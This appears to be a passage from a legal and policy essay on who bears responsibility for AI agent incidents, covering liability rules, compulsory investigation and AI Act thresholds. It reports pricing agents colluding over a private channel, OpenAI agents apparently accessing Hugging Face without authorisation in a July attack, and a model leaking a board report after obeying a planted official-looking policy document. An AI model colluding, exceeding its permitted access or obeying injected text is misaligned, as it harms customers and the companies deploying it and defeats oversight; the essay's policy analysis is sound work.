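Companies cannot avoid responsibility by delegating pricing to software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it. It is less clear when messages between agents amount to an agreement between companies that never told their agents to cooperate. Rerunning the agents without the private channel would show whether the high prices depended on those messages. If the prices did not depend on them, competition law may offer no remedy, even though customers pay the same high prices.

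Laws against hacking fit a malicious operator well, because the operator knows what the agents are for, but they fit the July attack less well. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that the offence depends on knowingly hacking a site, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A lawsuit may test a related question. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

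### Developer or deployer

Suppose the board-report leak depended on a model that defers to official-looking text, a document from an outsider, and a store the company had configured without upload checks. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the leak. The outsider is the most blameworthy but may never be found.

The developer can argue that it never saw the store and could not know which policies were genuine. The company can reply that it had no access to the model's weights and bought the model for this kind of work. It can add that the common frameworks for building such systems don't record provenance by default, which extends the dispute to the framework's supplier.

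Some US senators want AI developers to be liable for harm their systems cause. At a hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley described the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to Liu. He wants product-liability standards for AI developers (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). His planned bill conflicts with the position of much of the Republican Party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The law professor Paul Ohm told the hearing that existing laws may already provide some avenues.

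Making developers pay would encourage them to fix faults that customers can't see. But if developers paid for everything, deployers would have less reason to guard their upload forms. Making deployers pay for everything would weaken developers' incentive to fix those faults.

European law partly avoids the choice by letting the injured person recover full compensation from one party, which can then seek a contribution from the others. Article 82 of the GDPR does this for companies that share responsibility for the same unlawful processing. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a third party's act does not reduce the liability of a defective product's maker. However, the directive compensates people for harms such as injury and property damage, so a leaked customer number alone would probably not qualify.

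Reruns can show which party could have prevented the harm, but they can't settle whose responsibility it was to prevent it. In this example, the company could have restricted uploads cheaply, so there is good reason for it to bear much of the cost. That would change if the developer had seen its model obey planted policies in tests and had not warned customers. A contract can settle in advance who preserves the logs, how long the old model version stays available and who pays for the reruns.

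### Voluntary or compulsory investigation

OpenAI invited METR to examine the July attack, on terms that let OpenAI set the scope and remove non-public information. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's account, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, praised the researchers but objected that OpenAI had taken credit for an independent investigation under very restrictive terms. The commenter suggested that the law should force companies to submit to investigation after a severe enough incident.

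Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal body for this purpose. They would base it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can compel evidence, and requires operators to preserve wreckage and records. The body could also bring in outside experts such as METR.

Defenders of voluntary access can point to its speed, since METR was inside OpenAI eight days after the company's disclosure. Companies may also share less if every disclosure could lead to a subpoena. Supporters of compulsion can reply that voluntary access distorts the findings too, since METR admits that while drafting it thought about whether what it wrote would discourage future invitations. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden on companies by requiring a clear trigger, confining each investigation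 to the incident, protecting confidential information and giving one agency priority.

Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worrying that talk of auditing and verification is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is a strong reason to distrust a certificate that a model is safe, but a weaker reason to oppose powers to secure evidence, since an investigator can preserve logs, memory and model weights before anyone agrees on what they will show.

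Existing powers in the United States leave large gaps. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but counts only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Congress can question companies, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions as part of a planned Senate investigation, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the September hearing. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) argues that government should examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Three state lawmakers have asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A pact could standardise what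 companies preserve, but it could not force a company that didn't join to hand over its records.

### Rules for single models and rules for groups

Many duties in the AI Act depend on a model's properties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nine smaller models could form a harmful team without any of them reaching that threshold. Even for a large model, testing one agent can miss what a team does, as the sepsis experiments showed.

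Defenders of these rules can reply that developers must already consider more than the isolated model. The EU code of practice lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that providers should consider. The Act's definition of an AI system is also broad enough to include a team of agents that one company builds and sells as a product. If that product is high-risk, its provider has to manage the risks of the whole system.

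A developer still cannot test every team that its customers will build. The same models ranked differently in the sepsis and news experiments, so a model's good result in one team is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Deployers could test their own teams before use, which would help most under singular governance. In a marketplace, each company can test its own agents but may have no right to test anyone else's, so only the operator could require a joint trial.

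The timing of tests is a separate problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. It calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, because the risk also depends on the monitoring and procedures around a model. Apollo is building such a service and so stands to benefit from the argument, but the July attack supports its point about timing. An embedded evaluator might have connected the message board in May with the server outage in July. But the evaluator would not see a customer's shared memory or a rival company's agents in the same market.
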